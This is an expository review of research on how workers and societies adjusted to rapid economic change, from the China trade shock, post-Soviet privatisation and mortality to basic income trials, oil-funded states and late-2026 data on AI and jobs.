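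Conditions for adjustment were fairly favourable. Only about 2 per cent of young women with jobs were telephone operators at any one time, and AT&T took nearly sixty years to automate the whole network. A girl in Lowell could see the effects of automation in Lawrence and had fourteen years to choose another career. Young women adjusted less easily in cities that depended on factories, and in places where the Great Depression had left few employers hiring.

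### The China shock

China's share of American spending on manufactured goods rose from 2.0 per cent in 2000 to 7.9 per cent in 2007. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its factories could undersell American makers of furniture, textiles and electronics. Economists call this surge of imports the China shock.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, compare American commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. They measure a zone's exposure as

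exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × rise in China's share of the industry's US market)

where the sum covers all manufacturing industries. Suppose two zones each have a fifth of their workers in factories. In one they all make furniture, and China's share of the furniture market rises by 30 percentage points, so exposure is 6 points. In the other they make aircraft parts, where China's share rises by 1 point, and exposure is only 0.2.

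Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture, and that demand would help local factories too. To separate it from the growth of Chinese industry, economists look at what China sold to other rich countries in the same years. If Chinese furniture was also gaining market share in Europe and Japan, American demand was probably not the cause.

In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) estimate that the shock eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, and they attribute about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs to China. These figures do not fit together well, because official payrolls show a total loss of about 3.4 million jobs, a quarter of which is about 850,000. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) modelled the whole American economy and attributed only 550,000 lost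 factory jobs to the shock.

The local losses are easier to establish. For each increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much zones differed), a zone had lost about one in seven of its factory workers by 2019. More than a third of American factory workers lived in zones with at least that much exposure.

Few of these workers moved to growing cities or to other industries, although textbook models predicted that they would. Autor and colleagues find that most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with slower pay growth, while others stopped working. Factory workers in exposed zones became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere. They may have lacked money for a move or relied on relatives nearby, and the places where their skills were useful were often in trouble too. Over half of the long-run fall in factory employment came from young people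 who never took factory jobs.

Research since 2021 that follows individual workers shows that by 2013 the growth of other employment in exposed zones had made up for the lost factory jobs, and that these zones then added jobs faster than others. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) had suggested that these places had not recovered. It found lower employment rates and incomes there as late as 2019, although imports had stopped surging in 2010.

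Both findings can be true because the population also grew. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults and 700 jobs. It loses 50 factory jobs and gains 80 in shops and clinics, for a total of 730. If the number of adults rises to 1,080 over the same period, the employment rate falls from 70 to under 68 per cent.

The new jobs mostly went to people other than those who had lost work. Many were young adults, women, American-born Hispanics or immigrants, and they worked in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics. About two thirds of the overall employment growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. A local economy could therefore recover without any improvement for, say, a 58-year-old former furniture worker.

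Everyone could buy the cheaper imports. Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* describes the national gain as positive but small. Even with generous estimates of the benefit to consumers, Autor and colleagues calculate that average real incomes fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones. This calculation relies on a model of the national economy as well as the comparison between zones, so it is less certain than the finding that zones exposed to import competition fell behind. AEI's *You Autor Know* argues that opponents of trade have widely misunderstood the research.

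According to Autor and colleagues, job losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland than in the United States, because both countries greatly increased their exports to China. Japanese areas whose industries faced more Chinese imports even gained jobs, because their factories could buy cheap Chinese parts and sell more abroad.

The losses also changed politics. In the United States, exposed regions became more likely to elect Republicans from the right of the party, often in place of moderate Democrats. In Europe, exposed regions moved towards nationalist parties. In a note on the 2016 election, Autor and his co-authors estimated that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. That estimate assumes that the gap between exposed and unexposed counties equals the shock's full effect on votes, which nobody can check. The direction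 of the effect is more certain than its size. Voters hurt by the shock did gain influence, but not until more than a decade after the factories began to close.

### Job loss and death

Sick people are more likely to lose their jobs, so a high death rate among the unemployed doesn't prove that unemployment causes deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, therefore studied men who left a long-time employer while it was cutting a large part of its workforce, because mass layoffs remove healthy workers along with sick ones. They matched Pennsylvania earnings records from the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006.

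In the year after these men lost their jobs, their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than otherwise expected. If 4 men in 1,000 would normally have died that year, 6 to 8 did. The increase shrank quickly, but their death rate was still 10 to 15 per cent higher after twenty years. In an earlier version of the study, *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, Sullivan and von Wachter calculated that a man who lost his job at 40 would lose about a year and a half of life if the increase lasted.

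These men had the most to lose, because long service had usually brought them higher pay than they could get elsewhere. Employers may also have kept the fittest workers, which would exaggerate the effect. Studying whole-factory closures avoids that problem. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) examined closures in Sweden and found that men's death rate rose by 44 per cent over the following four years but not in the longer run. It found no overall increase among women. Sweden's generous benefits did not prevent the early deaths, though they may have helped the survivors recover.

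Multiplying these figures by the number of unemployed people in a recession would be wrong. Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that when American unemployment rose, suicides increased but the total death rate usually fell slightly, perhaps because people drove less and had more time to look after themselves. Losing a job in an otherwise working economy can be deadly for the person without raising the national death rate, whereas in Russia the national death rate rose enormously after communism.

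### The end of central planning

Under communist planning, officials decided what each factory made, where it got its materials and what it charged. Between 1989 and 1992 most of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union abandoned this system, probably the fastest peacetime change in how whole economies worked. Poland freed most prices on 1 January 1990 and Russia on 2 January 1992. China introduced markets one part of the economy at a time, starting in 1978.

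The figures below are approximate and come from official statistics. Life expectancy here means the average number of years a newborn boy would live if that year's death rates never changed.

| | Output in 1998 (1989 = 100) | Male life expectancy, 1990 | Male life expectancy, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 55 | 64 years | 59 years |
| Poland | 117 | 66 years | 70 years |
| China | 240 | 67 years | 70 years |

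Russian male life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, to below 58. *Russian mortality trends for 1991–2001* (Men and colleagues, 2003) estimated that 2.5 to 3 million more adults died in middle age over the decade than would have died if death rates had stayed at their 1991 level.

The output figures are less reliable, because Soviet factories had produced many things nobody wanted and new private businesses often hid their sales from the tax office. Russians' living standards therefore probably fell by less than measured output, but they certainly fell. Factories lost their suppliers when the Soviet Union split into fifteen countries. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, which wiped out most savings. Many firms kept their workers but stopped paying them for months, so unemployment stayed fairly low while many families had no wages.

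Poland's output also fell sharply, by nearly a fifth in two years, and unemployment passed 16 per cent in 1993, but output was back to its 1989 level by about 1996. Poland freed prices as abruptly as Russia, so that policy cannot by itself explain the Russian disaster. The Polish government was much slower than Russia's to privatise large state firms, and it roughly doubled the share of national income it spent on pensions.

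China's gradual reforms used a "dual-track" system, which Lau, Qian and Roland (2000) describe in *Reform without Losers*. A producer still had to deliver a fixed quota at the old price but could sell anything extra at the market price. This protected customers who would have lost from higher prices, while letting producers gain from extra output. Suppose a steelworks must deliver 100 tonnes at 10 yuan a tonne and the market price is 30. If it makes 130 tonnes, its old customers still pay 10 yuan a tonne for their 100 tonnes, and it can sell the other 30 for 900 yuan. If the government had freed all prices at once, those customers would have paid 2,000 yuan more for the same steel.

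Russia could not easily have done what China did. About 70 per cent of Chinese workers were farmers in 1978, and they could move to new workshops without any old factory closing. Only about one in seven Russian workers was a farmer. The Chinese state could also still enforce its quotas, while the Soviet state was collapsing. Tens of millions of Chinese workers did lose their jobs when the government restructured state firms in the late 1990s, but by then the economy was much larger and had many private employers.

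### Did rapid privatisation kill people?

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, blamed part of the rise in deaths on how quickly some governments gave away state firms. They defined mass privatisation as transferring at least a quarter of large state enterprises to private owners within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. They found that it was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in the death rate of working-age men across post-communist countries between 1989 and 2002.

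They suggested that unemployment was one reason. Soviet factories often ran the local clinic and nursery as well as paying wages, so a man who lost his job could lose those services too. In countries where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to a church, union, sports club or similar organisation, mass privatisation had no significant link with deaths. The Czech Republic, for example, gave away firms through vouchers while its male life expectancy rose.

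John Earle and Scott Gehlbach reanalysed the data in *Mass Privatization and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis: Is There Really a Relationship?* (2010). The link between mass privatisation and deaths disappeared when they recalculated which countries had carried out the policy and when, when they allowed a short delay before it could affect deaths, or when they allowed each country its own trend in mortality. They also found no sign that Russian regions with more privatisation had more deaths in the early 1990s, and little evidence that privatisation raised deaths through unemployment. Stuckler and his co-authors stood by their result. The national data cover only about two dozen countries, most of which changed many things at once, so they probably can't show whether mass privatisation increased deaths.

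*The Effect of Rapid Privatisation on Mortality in Mono-industrial Towns in Post-Soviet Russia* (Azarova and colleagues, 2017) compared ten Russian towns where the main industry was privatised quickly with ten similar towns where it was privatised slowly. Interviewers asked nearly 14,000 residents about the lives and deaths of their parents, siblings and male partners. After adjustment for drinking, smoking, poverty and other differences, working-age men in the fast towns had a death rate 13 per cent higher than those in the slow towns.

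The figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 1 to 26 per cent, and it relies on people's memories of events up to twenty years earlier. Private buyers may also have wanted different kinds of factory from the ones the state kept. Still, this is the best evidence that the speed of privatisation mattered. It does not show that privatisation was the main cause of the Russian crisis, because 13 per cent is far less than the total rise in deaths. Belarus privatised very little, and its male life expectancy also fell by more than three years in the first half of the 1990s.

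The main rival explanation is alcohol. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev cut the state's production of vodka and raised its price, and male life expectancy rose by about three years. The campaign ended in 1988, and drink became much cheaper relative to other goods when the state gave up its monopoly on vodka in 1992. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller studied Russian regions in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (2013) and concluded that the end of the campaign explained a large share of the later deaths, including some that the campaign had only postponed.

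This explains why working-age men died in such numbers while children and old people were much less affected. It doesn't explain the second fall in life expectancy, which followed the financial crash of 1998, a decade after the campaign. Alcohol and economic collapse are also compatible explanations, since men who had lost their savings and gone months without pay had more reason to drink, and vodka was cheap. Alcohol seems to have been the most important immediate cause of death, and the collapse one reason so many men drank themselves to death.

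### From equal vouchers to oligarchs

Russia began its privatisation in October 1992 by offering every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could exchange for shares. By mid-1994 the government had privatised more than 14,000 medium and large firms. But most people had little idea what a firm was worth and needed money for food, and many sold their vouchers for a few dollars. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who advised on the programme, calculated in *Privatizing Russia* (1993) that, at auction prices, all of Russian industry was worth about 12 billion dollars, roughly as much as one large American food company.

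Workers and managers usually got a majority of the shares in their own firm, but managers controlled the list of shareholders and could pressure workers to sell. Courts gave small shareholders little protection, and a manager could strip a firm of its profits by selling its products cheaply to a company he owned.

In late 1995 the Russian government borrowed from a few banks and pledged shares in oil and metal companies as security. It never repaid the loans, and the banks sold the shares in auctions they ran themselves, mostly to their own affiliates. One group obtained 38 per cent of Norilsk Nickel, the world's largest nickel producer, for 170 million dollars. The political scientist Daniel Treisman later pointed out that the scheme covered only about a dozen companies, and that several went to their existing managers. It was the most notorious step towards concentrated ownership, but there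 had been earlier ones.

Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2018), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, estimate that the richest tenth of Russians received less than 25 per cent of national income in 1990–91 and more than 45 per cent by 1996. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, find that 22 business groups controlled about 40 per cent of sales in the industries they surveyed. Housing stayed much more evenly spread. Tenants could take ownership of their flats almost for free. Because they lived there, they knew what they had, and a factory manager could not easily trick them out of it.

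### What protected people, and who could pay

Rapid change did the most harm when it affected a whole local economy at once. A small American city's telephone exchange could close its switchboards overnight without causing mass unemployment, because nearby shops and offices were still hiring. Furniture towns did worse, even though they lost their factories over years, because few other local employers offered comparable pay. For the same reason, Lancashire's hand-loom weavers could suffer for decades, although their trade declined much more slowly than Soviet industry.

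Older workers, people without savings and people in thinly populated areas tend to suffer most from job loss, according to research reviewed by Manning and Aguirre (2026) in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* They estimate that 6.1 million American workers, mostly in clerical jobs, are both highly exposed to AI and badly placed to find other work. Cash payments help people keep paying their bills and search for longer, but there is little evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs.

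East Germany is the strongest case for safety nets. After it switched to the West German currency in July 1990, roughly a third of its jobs disappeared within about three years, a faster loss than in Poland. Deaths among working-age men rose briefly, but life expectancy then climbed quickly. East Germany had adopted West German courts, pensions, hospitals and unemployment insurance, and West Germany sent it about 4 or 5 per cent of West German national income every year. Russia had no rich neighbour to provide either the money or the institutions, so comparing it with East Germany cannot separate their effects.

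Existing institutions also helped Poland. Most Polish farmland had stayed in private hands under communism, and many adults could remember a market economy, which almost no Russian could by 1992. Poles could also organise independently of the state through the Catholic Church and the Solidarity trade union. Russia was trying to create property law, a tax service and a private economy at the same time, and the first people to become rich could influence the writing of the rules.

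None of these changes produced enough surplus to compensate everyone comfortably. Dial switching brought only small gains in productivity. In Russia total output shrank, so the winners' gains could not have covered the losers' losses. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro estimate that the China shock raised average American welfare by 0.2 per cent, so the winners could in principle have compensated the losers, but with little room for waste. For example, if the winners gained 1 per cent of national income and the losers lost 0.8 per cent, full compensation would have taken four fifths of the gains, or all of them if each dollar of compensation cost $1.25 to provide.

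An economy that grew as much as some economic models of AI predict could easily compensate people. In the hypothetical country that becomes ten times as rich, the owners of capital could replace all the lost wages by giving up about 1 per cent of their income. But the United States was already rich enough to do far more for its furniture towns than it did. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced annual wage income by about $549 per adult in the average household, while government transfers rose by about $58 per person.

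## Trials and natural experiments on income without work

American factory towns got back little of what they lost to Chinese imports. If machines did nearly all the work, a government would have to replace most people's wages for the rest of their lives, and it could no longer tax those wages to fund this. Cash trials and lotteries give some idea of how people behave when part of their income doesn't depend on work, as do oil-dependent countries for governments whose revenue doesn't depend on workers.

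### A thousand dollars a month

The most thorough American trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023. OpenResearch, a nonprofit, studied 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with some of the funding from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Two charities gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years and gave the others $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent, and recipients kept it whether or not they worked.

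Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that guaranteed income payments reduced the share of recipients with a job by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less, so its total income rose by about 71 cents.

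The estimated fall in employment was 2.2 percentage points in surveys and 6.6 points in employers' reports to state governments. The figure of 3.9 combines both sources. The employers' reports leave out most gig work and self-employment, though recipients showed no sign of moving into either.

Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills. They stayed out of work for 0.8 months longer on average than the usual 7.8 months. Their next jobs were no better, although supporters of cash payments often hope that people will use the security to hold out for a better job. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. More recipients said they wanted to start a business, but hardly any more of them started one.

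CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* takes a more favourable view. Recipients in their twenties reduced their work the most and seem to have studied a little more. But the increase in study was small enough that it could be due to chance, and Vivalt and colleagues call the evidence for a shift to school only suggestive.

Recipients spent nearly all of the money, mainly on everyday things such as food, transport and going out. Parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*).

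*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found no improvement in recipients' physical health in either surveys or blood tests, although they went to hospitals and dentists more often and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. Three years may be too short for some benefits to appear. Stress and hunger fell sharply in the first year, and people were more satisfied with their lives, but these gains had largely disappeared by the second year. Extra cash may have been unusually valuable in the first year, which was the worst of the pandemic for many families.

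### Why small pilots disagree

Dozens of American cities have run their own trials, and many have reported that cash helps people find work. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, of which 30 randomly assigned people and published employment results. These 30 raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But the four largest, which included more than half of the recipients, reduced it by an average of 3.2 points.

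The larger trials deserve more weight. Half of the 30 trials paid 151 people or fewer. With 150 people in each group and about half of them in work, chance alone can shift the measured effect on employment by about 11 percentage points in either direction. In the average pilot, 37 per cent of participants also stopped answering surveys. A large pilot in Los Angeles lost 55 per cent, whereas OpenResearch still had answers from 96 per cent near the end. If people who are struggling drop out of one group more than the other, the comparison becomes misleading.

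In the four largest trials, employment fell by about 0.18 per cent for each 1 per cent that the payment added to household income. If the response stayed proportional, a payment that doubled household income would cut employment by about 18 per cent. This is a guess, because the typical payment was only a third of household income and hardly anyone has tried payments large enough to double it.

### Finland and Alaska

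Unlike the American trials, which gave people more money, Finland's trial of 2017 and 2018 mostly changed the conditions attached to benefits. The social insurance agency picked 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 and replaced their basic benefit with €560 a month, about the same amount. They no longer had to look for work to receive it, and they kept it if they found a job, so taking a job paid considerably better than before.

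Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen reported in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022) that the basic income made no clear difference to how many days people worked in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for other unemployed people, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the basic income.

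Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group. Only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group answered the survey, and people who were pleased with the scheme may have been more likely to reply. The trial's evidence about work is stronger because the employment data came from official records. Many of these people had been out of work for a long time, and lack of skills or poor health may have been a bigger obstacle to work than the benefit rules.

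Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the state with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble it before the payments began. They found no effect on employment but an increase of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work.

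Some Alaskans may well have worked less because of the dividend. But residents spend the money in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more people, and Jones and Marinescu think this hiring roughly offset the reduction in work. A trial that pays a thousand people around Dallas and Chicago is too small to increase local hiring in this way, so it may overstate how many jobs would be lost if everyone were paid. The dividend is also far too small to live on. It was $1,606 per person in 2019, and *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck, 2023) puts the household average at $3,900 a year.

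### A promise of twelve years in Kenya

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor people through their mobile phones, is running a much longer trial in rural Kenya. In 2018 it began paying every adult in 44 villages about 75 cents a day, enough for the most basic needs, and promised to continue for twelve years. Adults in another 80 villages received the same payments for only two years, and adults in 71 others received about $500 at once. Another 100 villages received nothing.

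Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023, *Universal Basic Income*) surveyed the villages after nearly two years, when all recipients had received about the same amount. In the villages with the twelve-year promise, households worked as many hours as before but shifted some of those hours from paid farm work to their own businesses. The number of non-farm businesses rose by a quarter, and their net revenues nearly doubled. People ate better, and fewer were depressed.

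The single payment helped businesses at least as much as the twelve-year promise did, but two years of small payments helped them less. Someone opening a shop needs a large sum at the start to buy stock. People with the twelve-year promise could save up for this, and many more of them joined savings clubs, in which everyone pays in and the members take turns receiving the pot. Their mental health also improved more than that of people who got the single payment, perhaps because they knew more money was coming.

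These villagers needed only money to start profitable work. An office worker whose skills a machine has made worthless might not find such work.

Payments in the twelve-year villages continue until 2030. The newer Kenyan results come from other GiveDirectly programmes. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, found that cash reduced work around the time of childbirth by 53 per cent and increased hospital births by 45 per cent. TIME (2026) reports that infant deaths fell by 48 per cent. The benefit faded quickly if the money arrived more than three months before or after the birth. Working less was probably one of the ways the cash saved lives, so a fall in working hours is not always harmful.

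GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that households that received about $1,000 were still spending roughly 12 per cent more than others up to seven years later. Researchers have not yet published the full study, and the charity has an interest in a favourable result.

### Lottery winners

Lotteries can give people far more money than any trial, and chance decides who wins. Researchers compare people who won different amounts, because winners and people who never play may differ in many other ways.

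Most lottery winners keep working. David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor earned about 11,000 kronor less a year. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a much larger response in the United States, where winners gave up about 50 cents of earnings for each dollar of extra yearly income. Richer American winners cut back more than poorer ones, which suggests that people on low wages still need most of their earnings after receiving some extra money. The two studies are hard to compare because researchers have to decide how much yearly income a single large prize represents. In the OpenResearch trial, people gave up about 16 cents of earnings for each dollar they received.

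Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after they won. Winners of larger prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were considerably smaller. Another Swedish study, which Miller and colleagues cite, found almost no difference in death rates or use of health care even ten years after the win.

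Gains in satisfaction lasted for lottery winners but faded quickly in the American trial. Part of the reason may be that a prize can pay off a mortgage and leave someone permanently richer, whereas the trial's recipients had saved very little and knew their payments would stop. But the trial's gains had already shrunk in the second year, with more than a year of payments left, so people may also have got used to the extra money.

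### Why losing a job hurts more than losing the income

Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed the same people in Germany as they moved in and out of work, which matters because unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs. Unemployment made people much less satisfied with their lives, and lower income explained only a small part of the drop.

In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues spent months in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. People had far more time to read but borrowed about half as many library books as before. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, company outside the family, a shared purpose and a position in society, as well as wages.

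The status of being unemployed seems to matter a great deal. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement and were no longer expected to have a job, though their daily routines changed little. In another German study, unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than workers but enjoyed an average day about as much, since they could do pleasant things while others were at work.

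If shame causes most of the harm of unemployment, that harm might shrink in an economy where hardly anyone had a job. Andrew Clark found some support for this in Britain, where unemployment reduced men's happiness less when more people around them were also out of work.

A trial in Bangladesh, by contrast, found that work improved mental wellbeing much more than cash alone. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) offered some Rohingya refugees simple paid survey work and gave others the same amount of money without any work. Of those who worked, 66 per cent were willing to do the work temporarily without pay. Few people in the camps could work legally, so having no job was normal and hardly a sign of personal failure. But they also had few other ways to fill the day. In a rich society, clubs, sport and volunteering might provide some of what the refugees got from work.

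Cash trials are informative about people who work fewer shifts because they receive a monthly payment, but studies of unemployment are a better guide to the very different position of people whose skills nobody wants. Retirement suggests that people can live well without work if they have money, company and a respectable reason for not working. But most retired people worked for decades first, and there is little evidence about people who grow up expecting never to be needed.

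### Does oil weaken democracy?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that the more a country depended on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how officials spend them. These governments can also afford generous benefits and large security forces.

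Many oil countries might have been dictatorships anyway. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Bad government can also make a country look more dependent on oil by ruining its other industries. To address both problems, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo in 2011 followed each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, to see whether it became less democratic as its oil income rose. The countries generally did not, and some of the results pointed towards more democracy.

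Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s. Many governments then took over their oil industries and began to receive the money themselves. Andersen and Ross split Haber and Menaldo's data into the periods before and after about that time, and found that oil had made a move to democracy less likely only in the later period.

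This largely reconciles the two findings, since the theory is about governments with oil revenue, not countries with oil in the ground. But it doesn't settle the question, because much of the later evidence comes from the Middle East, where monarchies and foreign alliances also helped rulers stay in power, and Menaldo argues that weak governments turn to oil because they cannot collect other taxes. Ross's own 2015 review of the research concluded that oil helps dictatorships last, but the evidence that it destroys established democracies is much thinner.

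### Norway, Alaska and Kuwait

Norway has had a constitution since 1814, and by 1913 both men and women could vote. It was already a democracy when prospectors found its first large oil field in 1969, so elected politicians and experienced officials decided what to do with the money. They taxed the oil companies heavily and in 1990 created a fund, which is now worth about two trillion dollars. The government aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value each year, through the ordinary budget, and pays no dividend to individuals.

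Norwegians also continued to pay high taxes on their wages. Their government gained a great deal of oil income but still needed workers, so Norway's success in managing its windfall is a poor test of what happens when people's labour no longer matters. It therefore doesn't refute Drago and Laine's intelligence curse.

Alaska also had an elected government before companies found oil at Prudhoe Bay in 1968. The state raised $900 million by auctioning drilling rights the following year and soon spent it, which helped persuade voters to create a permanent fund in 1976. The legislature later added the dividend. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, which left schools, police and the dividend competing for much of the same oil and investment income.

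Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the yearly dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half to help with a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans could still vote him out, but even in a democracy the promised income depended on each year's budget.

Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family depended on merchants for money. In 1938 the merchants forced the emir to accept an elected council, which he dissolved within months. Oil exports began in 1946, and the ruler no longer needed the merchants' taxes. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how the merchants gave up their claim to a share in government and received a share of the new wealth instead.

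Kuwaiti citizens get free health care and schooling, and most of those with jobs work for the government. They have elected a parliament since 1963, which is unusual in the Gulf, but emirs have suspended it several times, most recently in 2024. Kuwait set up an investment fund in 1953, long before Norway did, so the funds cannot explain why Norwegians have so much more control over their government.

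The order of events fits these three cases well, but strong institutions do not guarantee a good outcome. Venezuela was one of Latin America's most stable democracies in the 1970s, but oil revenue later helped Hugo Chávez weaken its courts and parliament. He was elected after years of falling incomes, so poor management of the oil money had damaged the democracy before he took office.

### When everyone can stop working

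Someone still has to do the work that recipients of a basic income give up. In the Kenyan villages, people from outside seem to have taken over the farm jobs. If a whole country worked less today, it would produce less and collect less tax, so economists worry about even a small fall in hours. In a post-scarcity economy, machines would produce the goods, and a fall in employment of four percentage points would hardly matter. The trials provide the most evidence on how much people work, which would be the least important outcome in such an economy. They provide much less evidence on whether people would be content over decades, or what their children would do at school if no job depended on it.

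A permanent income might change people's behaviour more than a temporary one. Someone who leaves a career for three years may struggle to return, so people in a trial have good reason to keep working. With a payment for life, they could retire at forty or never start work. Alaska's dividend is permanent and Kenya's payments last twelve years, but neither is enough to live on comfortably without work.

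The Gulf oil monarchies still need plenty of labour, but they hire it from abroad. Foreigners make up about two thirds of Kuwait's population and do most of the work in private companies, but they cannot vote, and the government can send them home. They have very little political power even though the economy needs them, because employers can replace each of them and they have trouble organising. Kuwaiti citizens, whose labour the economy needs far less, receive much more from the state.

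This fits Trammell and Ho's point that states support people whose labour they don't need, but Gulf rulers also pay because they fear revolt. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra spending on housing, wages and benefits. Its king didn't need his subjects' labour any more than he had the year before, but he had seen two other Arab rulers lose power.

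## Current data and expert forecasts on AI's economic effects

In late 2026 most people in rich countries still lived on wages, and AI had not caused mass unemployment. Young people were struggling to find their first office job, but economists disagreed about whether AI was the reason.

### The pace of AI progress

METR estimates the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. But the tests are no longer hard enough for the best models, and by May METR regarded results above 16 hours as unreliable. The tasks are also mostly self-contained software work, and few employers would accept a 50% success rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham,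 Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, from 2019, about 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. This doesn't measure how much more the newest models can do.

### Jobs in late 2026

American unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, up from fewer than 10,000 a month in 2025. AI created some of these jobs. *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that spending on data-centre construction nearly doubled in a year, which helped builders and factories add almost 200,000 jobs. Layoffs in October were the lowest since mid-2024. The bank economist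 Bill Adams said that the labour market was not seeing mass job losses from AI (*Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market*, Missoula Current, 2026).

Other figures were worse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and unemployment fell partly because people left the labour force. Average hourly pay had risen by 3.0 per cent in a year, and prices by nearly 4 per cent.

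*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would have produced. The number of white-collar jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. Employers have mostly hired fewer people rather than laying people off. The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and many firms had overhired during the pandemic.

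### The "canaries"

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month.

To decide which jobs are exposed to AI, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used earlier research in which GPT-4 rated the tasks that make up each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if this would require additional software. The researchers ranked occupations by score and divided them into five groups. Because the scores measure what AI could do, the researchers also used data from Anthropic on what people actually ask its model Claude to do.

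They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

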